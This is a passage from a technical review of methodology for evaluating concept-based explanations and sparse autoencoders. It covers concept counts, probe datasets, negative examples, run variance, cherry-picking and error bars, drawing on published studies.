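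The best evidence from human participants comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested 125 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw ten images and, for each one, marked which concepts on a list, such as "bed" or "sofa", were present. A screen turned their answers into scores for four classes, and they guessed which class the model had predicted. Separate groups received 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth group received ten example images per class instead.

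| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

(For the concept groups, the last row counts the class with the highest score according to the participant's own answers.)

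Recognition fell as the list grew, although participants spent more time on each image. They spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so some may have started to skim. Longer lists did not improve predictions either. Predictions were only slightly better with any of the three lists than with the example images, and individual results varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points.

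Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing what share of the model's predictions each one explained correctly. Of the participants, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts.

There is good evidence for a limit, but weaker evidence that it should be 32. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the figure is based on participants' preferences rather than a collapse in their performance. The largest measured drop in recognition was between 8 and 16 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues also note that most participants knew little about machine learning, and that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation if it were more correct. The concepts also had names, and people may manage fewer when they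 have to work out what a group of image crops means, as with ACE or CRAFT.

The limit applies to the concepts a person has to read. A method can still extract hundreds of concepts and display the ten that matter for one prediction, but the full set is too large to be a readable explanation. Network Dissection uses all 1,197 of Broden's concepts, about 37 times the suggested maximum.

### Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

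An SAE has two sizes, the total number of features in its dictionary and the average number active for any one token, called L0. A token is the word or word fragment that a language model processes at each step. Only a few features are active for each token, so people don't read the whole dictionary. Changing either size can change the SAE's scores.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models. The dictionaries had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with six target values of L0 for each size. Of their eight metrics, these four show most clearly how dictionary size affected the results on the larger model, Gemma-2-2B:

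| Metric | What it tests | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the SAE's reconstruction | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and use the description to predict which texts activate it | Better |
| Absorption | Whether a feature fails to activate on some of the words it should cover | Worse, but only slightly for the Matryoshka design |
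| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features removes an unwanted concept | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka |

Loss recovered is (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the model's normal prediction error, H₀ is its error when zeros replace the layer's activations, and H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. If H = 2, H₀ = 12 and H* = 3, the score is (3 − 12) / (2 − 12) = 0.9.

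Absorption happens because training penalises an SAE for using many features at once. Every pig is a mammal, so activating both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature is redundant. The SAE can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might activate on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. A larger dictionary has room for a greater number of specific features, and therefore for more of these exceptions.

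For spurious correlation removal, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on texts in which, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then set the 20 features most closely tied to gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier recognises professions in a balanced set of texts. Most designs scored lower with a larger dictionary. This doesn't seem to be because 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, since most designs still did worse when anywhere from 5 to 500 features were deleted. The original ReLU design improved between 16,000 and 65,000 features, but its scores were the lowest of all. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split general concepts into fragments. The Matryoshka design avoids this by learning several levels of generality at once.

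Karvonen and colleagues found the same split between improving and worsening metrics in Gemma Scope, a separate collection of SAEs with up to a million features. The pattern may not apply to every model, since the metrics that use labelled concepts behaved quite differently on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Dictionaries of all sizes were also trained on the same amount of text. Karvonen and colleagues note that larger ones may benefit from more, so some of the decline could be due to too little training.

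The improvement in automated interpretability is weaker evidence than it seems, because SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a language model with random weights scored only slightly lower on this metric than SAEs trained on the real model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) leaves absorption out of its audit of SAEBench because the metric diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

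A dictionary can also be too small. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how correlated features break SAEs that are too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested how accurately single SAE features detect known concepts in eight datasets, and found that the effect of dictionary size was complex and depended on the dataset.

L0, the number of active features, also complicates these comparisons. Many of SAEBench's metrics correlate strongly with L0, so an apparent effect of dictionary size may come from a change in L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing every new method at several L0 values between 20 and 200. Their design used three dictionary sizes and six L0 values, which required 18 SAEs for each architecture and layer.

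### What to hold equal

The simplest rule that seems fair is to give every method the same number of concepts. Anyone can check this, but the count must refer to the same thing for every method, such as a single class or the whole model. In the 50-class animal example, the method of Yeh and colleagues uses by far the fewest concepts for the whole model but the most for a single class (53, against 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT), because all classes share the same 53. Equal counts also favour MCD and HU-MCD, because one of their concepts can contain many directions.

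Matching the number of concepts each method shows the user fits the purpose of an explanation better than matching the number it extracts. Evaluators could allow every method to display, say, 16 concepts for each prediction. They would then have to measure faithfulness using only those 16, because otherwise the score would include concepts the user never saw. Kumar and Ahuja make a similar objection to ICE, MCD and HU-MCD, which can account for the model's full output only by including a leftover part that users can't interpret.

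Displayed concepts are not equally hard to read; a word takes less effort than a group of image crops. Reading time in a small pilot study could provide a common scale, since it differed clearly between lists of 8 and 32 concepts. No published comparison discussed here has matched methods by reading time, so for now evaluators can report it but have little basis for requiring it.

Scoring each method along a whole curve avoids choosing one number and reveals crossings like the one between MCD and HU-MCD, but it takes more computation. Testing five numbers of concepts with three random seeds on three layers requires 45 runs per method. At the training times Le Bail and colleagues reported for one layer, these runs would take about 10 hours for ClassifSAE and at least 63 hours for HI-Concept.

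For most comparisons, plotting the score at several numbers of displayed concepts is worth the extra work. In the animal example, the evaluators could use 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts per prediction, and publish the total number extracted next to each score. Before running anything, they should choose which of these numbers will give the main result, and 16 is reasonable given the participants' preferences. If a method's number of extracted concepts needs tuning, they should tune it on separate samples. For an SAE, they would also report dictionary size and L0. Studies with people can't cover every point, but testing 8 and 32 would show whether a method's advantage depends on a long list. If two methods' curves cross, the report should give the number of concepts at which they cross instead of averaging the curves to pick a winner.

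## Choosing the data that define the concepts

In an evaluation, the concept "dog" means whatever the pictures chosen to represent dogs have in common. If an evaluator swaps them for other pictures with the same label, the explanation can change even though the model, layer and method stay the same. Most of the evidence for this comes from supervised methods, but unsupervised methods also depend on the choice of images, because they can find only the concepts that their probe images contain.

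### One model, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same model twice, using a different probe dataset each time. The model was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365. The probe datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), which both belong to the Broden collection and have labels for objects and parts. The researchers used 60% of each dataset to learn explanations, 20% to tune settings and 20% to report results.

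The simplest of the three methods tested predicts the model's output from a weighted list of the concepts that people have labelled in the picture. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

The next method, Network Dissection, found labels for 123 units with both datasets. In the main text, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the two labels were very different for 60 of these units (49%), but the appendix gives 69 (56%). The count depends on which labels they judge to be similar. For example, they treat "computer" and "TV" as similar, but in the appendix they treat "car" and "bus" as different. The difference is clearer for unit 239, which is labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

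A unit might respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case both labels would be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both concepts. The check probably misses some units because the two datasets use different names for the same object. ADE20k has the labels "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". For all 18 units with one of those Pascal labels, the appendix lists an overlap of 0.0 on ADE20k. The mismatched names would produce these zeros even if the units responded to those objects.

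Finally, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts and compared the two versions of each by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average is 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table. Recalculating from the 32 values gives a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably reports the median. Either way, the two vectors are typically almost at right angles. The highest similarity was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the lowest was −0.024, for "rock".

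The concepts were learned reasonably well from both datasets. A picture containing the concept scored higher than one without it 92% of the time on average with ADE20k, and 88% with Pascal. But in a layer with 512 units, many different directions can separate the same pictures about equally well, so some of the disagreement might also appear between two halves of a single dataset. Anyone repeating the experiment should measure the disagreement between such halves as a baseline.

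### Base rates

A concept's base rate is the share of images that contain it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images (roughly 730 of those used for learning) and 0.5% of ADE20k images (roughly 60). Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations diverge because the datasets contain different things.

For Network Dissection, the base rate alone can rule out a label. The method compares the labelled regions with only the 0.5% of image positions where a unit is most active. If a dog fills 3% of every picture it appears in, dogs cover 0.015% of ADE20k's total area. A unit that marks every dog perfectly then scores at most 0.015 / 0.5 = 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.04. In Pascal, dogs would cover 0.36% of the area and the same unit could score 0.72, so it would count as a dog detector on Pascal but not on ADE20k.

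Matching base rates would not always make a concept's vectors similar across datasets. "Chair" has similar rates in ADE20k (16.7%) and Pascal (13.5%), yet its two vectors have a similarity of only 0.034. The pictures also differ. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, and suggest a way to check the resemblance. The evaluator replaces the model's final layer with a new one, trained on the probe images to reproduce the model's original predictions, and measures how often the two sets of predictions match. They matched 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier with probe images from its own test set, the figure was 89.3%. The test takes little compute and is worth running,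 but ADE20k has almost twice as many images as Pascal, which may explain part of the difference between them. A fair comparison would first cut both datasets to the same size.

### Must a concept be easier to learn than the class?

If a model recognises bedrooms by first recognising beds, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of an ImageNet model. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures containing the concept above the others, and adjusted the scores for base rates. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as plumage and 65.9% for species.

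They also looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten scene classes, as identified by a method that expresses a prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors. By a count from their table, 36 of the 50 concepts were harder to learn than the class they explained. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far when they conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, because a class can be easier to recognise than any of the clues to it. Suppose a model detects five independent clues, each with 70% accuracy, and predicts the class by majority vote. It will be right 84% of the time, even though every clue it uses is harder to recognise than the class.

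The comparison is also uneven because the researchers trained a classifier for any concept with more than ten positive examples, whereas Places365 has thousands of training pictures for each class. Some concepts may score badly only because few pictures show them.

Applying the rule strictly would also produce odd explanations. "Bathroom" would lose all five of its concepts, and "art gallery" would keep "binder" but lose "painting", "drawing", "frame" and "sculpture".

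The finding still matters to anyone who relies on a concept vector, because if a classifier can barely detect toilets, its vector represents "toilet" poorly, however useful toilets are to the model. Requiring a minimum accuracy on held-out examples at the explained layer addresses this problem directly, whereas comparing the concept with the class does not.

### How negative examples change a vector

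A vector can also encode a second concept along with the intended one, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. By their definition, a vector for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if every picture containing a triangle scores higher on it than every picture without one.

They produced the effect deliberately with three versions of Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, a small similarity appeared. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost the same. Concepts that exclude each other tended to have negative similarity, so a vector for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green".

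Entanglement can make an irrelevant concept look important. With the dataset in which only triangles were red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of that class's definition. The model made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red.

Nobody controls which concepts appear together in photographs, so the choice of negative examples matters. Nicolson and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, with 70 images per concept. With random images as negatives, the concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images in which experts had labelled the concept "absent".

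Using "absent" images as negatives improved accuracy but also changed what the vectors meant. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their vectors should point away from each other. With "absent" negatives, however, "irregular vascular structures" was the only concept whose vector had a positive similarity (0.11) to the one for "regular vascular structures". This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect it arose because the two concepts share a set of "absent" images.

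An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two units, one for how visible the structures are and one for how regular they are. Images with regular structures have activations (3, 1), images with irregular ones have (3, −1), and images without structures have (0, 0). A simple way to compute a CAV is difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples.

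| Negative examples | Vector for "regular" | Vector for "irregular" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without structures | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| Equal mix of all three kinds | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Images of the opposite kind | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |

The positive examples are the same in every row. In the first row, both vectors mostly mean "structures are visible", and only the last row isolates regularity. An evaluator should therefore use regular structures as the negatives to test whether irregularity matters to the model, and images without vascular structures to test whether the model responds to these structures at all.

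Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither negative set gives meaningful TCAV scores for the clinical concepts in the melanoma experiment, because one produced inaccurate classifiers and the other produced vectors that apparently represented something else. Yet irregular features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers with either set. Agreement with experts is therefore weak evidence that a score is meaningful if nobody has checked what the vector represents.

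A concept vector can also encode position. When Nicolson and colleagues used positive examples with stripes on only one side, the vector represented stripes on that side. In the melanoma study, the vector for "dark borders" depended mainly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images made the classifier more accurate, but the bias towards the top mostly remained.

### Why accuracy is not enough

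Papers often use the accuracy of the concept classifier as evidence that the vector represents its label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this with 148 object concepts and a ResNet-50. For each concept, they trained an ordinary classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected false positives, images without the object that the classifier had accepted, and used them as the positive examples for a second classifier.

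The second classifier was trained without any labelled examples of the concept. It still detected the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. The two vectors had an average similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

This is good evidence that a vector can reach high accuracy despite having learned the wrong thing, but weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary vector is wrong. The second classifier was trained on images selected using the first, so their vectors were bound to resemble each other. Some of the misclassified images may also have contained things that look like the object.

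A more direct test was to replace the background of each test image with a random one. If the classifier recognises horses by their pasture, it should fail on these images. The table shows the results for five ways of learning a vector, and the share of the positive evidence that came from the object itself.

| How the vector was learned | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence on the object |
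|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on object outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The ordinary classifiers' accuracy drops almost to chance on images with pasted backgrounds. These backgrounds look unnatural, which could lower any classifier's accuracy, but the vectors trained on outlines lose much less accuracy on the same images. The ordinary classifiers therefore seem to depend heavily on backgrounds. One vector for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

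Ranking the methods by normal accuracy would put the outline-trained vectors last, although they hold up best when the background changes. But none of the five does well, and outlines are available only for concepts with a definite place in the picture. For object concepts, evaluators should report accuracy with random backgrounds alongside normal accuracy.

### How many random examples, and how many runs

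Even with a fixed set of concept examples, a CAV changes when the analyst draws new random negatives. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) measure this variation by summing the variances of the vector's components across runs. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this sum falls in proportion to 1/N when the number of random examples N is large. Experiments with image, tabular, text and image-text models roughly match this rate.

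For one layer of a ResNet-50, the curve that best fits their measurements is

variance = 7.71/N + 0.0999.

With 30 random examples this gives 0.357, and with 300 it gives 0.126. The first term shrinks tenfold, but the total only falls to about a third because the constant stays the same. The theory doesn't include this constant, which may come from the way the classifier is fitted. With difference of means, the constant at the same layer is only 0.0106.

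The TCAV score behaves differently. For some images, a push along the vector barely changes the class score, so a tiny change in the vector can turn a small rise into a small fall. These flips can keep the TCAV score unstable even when the vector has almost settled. At the same ResNet-50 layer, the fitted variance of the TCAV score is 0.0396/N + 0.00134. An evaluator with 300 random images could use them in two ways:

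- One run with all 300 gives a variance of 0.00147, or a standard deviation of 0.038.
- Ten runs with 30 each give a variance of 0.00266 per run. Averaging the ten scores divides this by ten, for a standard deviation of 0.016.

Splitting the images across several runs more than halves the noise. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs of modest size for TCAV scores, but as many random examples per run as possible when the concept vector must be stable. The right numbers depend on the model, so a short pilot is better than a universal number. Thirty runs of 50 images would bring the standard deviation down to about 0.008 at this layer, whereas the fitted curve for one layer of BERT implies about 0.03 with the same number of runs and examples per run.

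Averaging over more runs does not correct for a pasture appearing in every horse picture, because all the runs share the same concept examples. It also does not remove any bias from using few negatives, which an evaluator can look for by comparing the average scores obtained with two different numbers of negatives.

Wenkmann and Garreau favour difference of means for stable vectors, as it has the lowest variance for a given amount of computing time in their comparison on tabular data. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this method barely improves with more concept examples, because a few counterexamples hardly change an average. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one without grass has little effect. The method can therefore produce very similar vectors on every run that all represent the wrong concept, so a small variance should never replace a check of what the vector represents.

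### Altered concept examples

A CAV is often trained on only a few dozen positive examples, which makes it vulnerable to changes in them. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge showed that subtle changes to these examples can reverse an explanation without any change to the model. They made stripes look unimportant to a model's recognition of zebras, and corgis look important to its recognition of honeycombs. The effect varied with the class, concept and layer, but the changes often also worked on layers and models they were not designed for.

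Deliberate tampering is probably rare in research, but it is a more realistic worry when a company has to explain its model to a regulator and supplies the concept examples itself. Ordinary noise also shifted the scores, so compression or resizing might affect an honest evaluation too. The evaluator should publish the exact image files with checksums, which reveal later changes but not whether the files were sound to begin with. An auditor should therefore also collect a second set of examples independently and compare the results.

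### What to fix and publish

For the classifier with 50 animal classes, the evaluators could write the following rules before training any vector.

| Choice | Rule to fix in advance | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Images like the model's training data, and the same images for every method | Files, checksums and the retrained-layer result |
| Base rates | A minimum number of positive examples per concept | Each concept's share of images, and of image area for Network Dissection |
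| Negative set | Negatives that match the question, such as spotted animals for "striped" | The negative images and the similarities between related concept vectors |
| Sample size | The same number of positives and negatives for each concept | Both numbers, with results for a second number of negatives |
| Repeats | About 30 runs, adjusted after a pilot | The average score and its spread across runs |
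| Data split | Separate images for learning, tuning and checking the vectors, none of which serve as test samples | The list of images in each part |

The evidence justifies requiring all of these disclosures. It gives weaker support for requiring specific numbers, because the number of runs needed depends on the model and nobody has established how many positive examples are enough. Unsupervised methods have no labelled negatives, but the rules on source, repeats and data split still apply to them.

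If a second suitable probe dataset exists, evaluators should repeat the analysis with it. The finding that a concept matters is much safer if it holds with both datasets. If the results conflict, evaluators should limit each claim to images like those in the probe dataset that produced it.

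## Selecting test classes, samples and concepts without cherry-picking

After settling the layer, the number of concepts and the probe data, evaluators still have to choose which classes, test inputs and concepts to score or show, which examples illustrate each concept, and which runs to report. Any of these choices can make a method look better than it is, even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, an author with room for one figure will naturally pick concepts that are easy to recognise.

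### What two well-known papers selected

| | ACE | Yeh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Classes scored | 100 drawn at random from 1,000 | All 50 |
| Inputs scored | 1,000 random validation images from those 100 classes | 2,965 held-out images |
| Classes illustrated | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts illustrated | The four most important in each class | The most important in each class, if a quality score exceeds 0.8 |
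| Examples of each concept | Three drawn at random | The image patches closest to the concept vector |

To test ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues drew classes and images at random. They found that removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Because the draws were random, something similar probably holds for the other 900 classes. The experiment can't support claims about any single class, because each contributed only about ten images.

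The three illustrated classes support much less. They show that ACE can produce recognisable concepts, but if it failed on a fifth of all classes, three classes chosen at random would still all look fine about half the time. The main text gives no rule for choosing these three, so the chance of seeing no failures may have been higher. Drawing the examples of each concept at random was a better decision, since a messy concept would probably have produced some messy examples.

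Another ACE experiment shows how a few numbers can make selected pictures informative. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image and checked whether the network still recognised the class. Their figure includes a zebra collage that the network recognised. They also report that it recognised more than 80% of the collages for only 20 classes, including zebra. Without that count, readers couldn't tell that zebra is in the best fifth of classes.

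The cut-off that Yeh and colleagues used is harder to interpret. Their quality score is the average similarity between a concept vector and the patches closest to it within the class. A figure limited to scores above 0.8 shows what high-scoring concepts look like, but not how many concepts score that high. It may also leave out a concept that strongly influences the model but has no clear meaning, which a user would want to know about. Yeh and colleagues put the full results in an appendix, but the number of concepts that failed the cut-off belongs next to the figure.

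### How much picking the best adds

Suppose a method extracts 50 concepts whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.15. The best four will average about 0.77, because the top four of 50 normal draws lie on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean (0.50 + 1.8 × 0.15 = 0.77). The worst four from the same method will average about 0.23.

The gain also grows with the number of concepts. If a second method extracts 500 concepts with the same distribution of scores, its best four will average about 0.90. A comparison of "top concepts" would put the second method well ahead, although its typical concept is no better. The number of concepts differs by almost this much on the animal classifier, where ICE extracts 500 and the method of Yeh and colleagues extracts 53.

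A high score may also be partly luck. If half of the variance in the first method's scores came from measurement noise, for example from having few raters, the same four concepts would average only about 0.63 when scored again on new data. Evaluators who select concepts on one set of samples therefore need to score them on another.

Selecting among runs has the same effect. The design suggested earlier requires 45 runs per method. If the runs differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would still score about 0.04 above the average. A competing method run only once, with default settings, would not get this advantage.

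Outsiders can rarely detect cherry-picked explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the model to decide differently. It compares a standard explanation method with a restricted version, as a provider might use to avoid mentioning a sensitive attribute such as sex. The experiment used 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation method, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people in each run. The restricted version changed fewer features in 25 of 100 pairs matched by seed, although having fewer options should force it to change more. This can happen because the method stops at the first explanation that works, and the restriction can steer it away from unnecessary changes. Differences between seeds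 were also often larger than the effect of the restriction, so an auditor could not reliably detect the restriction from such averages.

Checking a few cases did not help much either. In one example from Hinns and colleagues, an auditor who compares ten explanations with the provider's stated rule finds nothing wrong, while 100 explanations include eight that break it. They also point out that rerunning published code shows only that it can produce the reported result, not how many other runs were left out. The same argument applies to concept extraction, which also depends on seeds and settings, although their experiments did not involve concepts.

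### Why top examples mislead

Most papers illustrate a concept with the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be badly misleading. They fed more than 600,000 sentences from four collections to BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one collection would have given the unit a confident and probably wrong label.

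To check whether unit 221 was unusual, two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set came from the top of a unit's range or from a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a unit's range | 25 | 80% |
| Top of a random direction's range | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

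Each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average across the collections. Random directions looked as meaningful as units, so finding a pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that the model uses the direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and share a topic. Each collection of sentences fills a different region, so the same direction ends in a different neighbourhood for each collection. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns: one found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

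Some directions did have a stable meaning. To find them, the researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce, but most patterns found in one collection did not hold in the others.

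### Scoring the whole activation range

Top examples would be a problem even with a single dataset, because a description that is too broad can still fit all of them. Suppose a unit responds only to lizards and someone labels it "animal". Every top image contains an animal, so raters will give the label full marks, although the unit doesn't respond to other animals. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that rating descriptions on top examples, a common test, measures only recall, which here is the share of highly activating inputs that fit the description.

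In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the described concept across all images. "Animal" would score poorly because images of dogs and birds leave the unit inactive. Labelling all of ImageNet's validation images for one description would cost about $600, so the researchers needed a sample. A simple random sample works badly for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no lizards.

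The paper addresses this with importance sampling. SigLIP, an image-text model that takes little compute, first predicts which images show the concept. The method is then more likely to select images whose activation and SigLIP prediction suggest a strong effect on the correlation. To correct for this, it divides each image's contribution by how much it raised that image's chance of selection, so an image that was made ten times as likely to appear counts one-tenth as much. This needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

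Oikarinen and colleagues used the method to compare five ways of describing units, with 100 random units from each of two image classifiers and 90 images per description. The best, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that use large language models to write descriptions averaged 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that descriptions written from the images that activate a unit most are too specific to fit weaker activations.

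The low scores are more convincing than the ranking. Members of the same group developed the two best methods, and the winning version of Linear Explanations was trained on SigLIP's labels. The researchers also relied partly on SigLIP to choose the images and interpret the ratings. When they interpreted the ratings without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead on one of the two classifiers was small compared with the uncertainty (0.151 against 0.123, each with a standard error of nearly 0.02).

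Evaluators also need to take care with inputs that don't activate a concept. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test in which a language model reads a description of an SAE feature and judges whether the marked words in a text fit it. In the stored tests for GPT-2, texts that activated the feature had 1.9 marked words on average, while the others had 3.6. A simple rule that knew how many words the test marked in non-activating texts, but never read the description, achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen found no sign that the models had used the number of marked words, or that published rankings were wrong. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the description is good. Evaluators should build activating and non-activating examples in the same way, and report how well a rule scores without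 the explanation.

Illustrations can also cover a concept's full range of activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) shows images at several activation levels for features of an image classifier. An evaluator could divide a concept's activations into five bands and draw two random examples from each. If the top band shows lizards and the middle one shows gravel, readers will see that "lizard" is at best a partial description of the concept.

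### How many inputs, and from how many classes

A score from a sample is only an estimate. For a score that is a proportion p of n independent inputs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and an approximate 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors on either side. A score of 80% on 50 inputs has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points and an interval from 69% to 91%. On 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 1.3 points and the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Two methods that score 75% and 85% on separate sets of 50 images could easily be equally good.

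Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred inputs because its intervals are usually too narrow. For example, if an explanation succeeds on all 50 inputs, the formula gives an error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 93% to 100%.

It also assumes that the inputs are independent, and inputs from the same class usually aren't. An explanation that relies on "snow" may work for nearly every photograph of a polar bear, so the 50th bear adds little to what the first ten showed. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

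1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of inputs per class and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two inputs from the same class. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 images spread over 100 classes carry as much information as about 530 independent ones. The same number of images from ten classes are worth only about 92, and the standard error for a score of 80% rises from 1.3 points to 4.2.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Problems from the same template were close copies of each other, with ρ around 0.74, whereas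 ρ was only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Photographs of one animal probably fall in between, so evaluators should estimate ρ in a pilot.

The correction matters when evaluators sample some classes to generalise to others. If they draw 20 images from each of the 50 animal classes and make claims only about those 50, differences between classes add no sampling error. If they test a single class, no formula lets them generalise to others, because they have a sample of one class however many images they use.

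Methods should also be tested on the same inputs. If one method scores 80% and another 77%, each on a separate set of 1,000 images, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so it could be due to chance. If both use the same images and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 2.5 points and the difference is statistically significant. Miller recommends this paired comparison because it reduces the error without requiring more test data.

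### Other classes, model errors and shifted data

Many methods extract concepts separately for each class. Testing these concepts only on images of their own class can't detect false positives on other classes. Suppose a "zebra" concept is active in 95% of zebra images and 10% of all others. A test on zebra images alone would measure only the 95%. In a test set of 1,000 images, 20 of which show zebras, the concept would be active in 19 zebra images and 98 others, so only 16% of the images that activate it would show a zebra.

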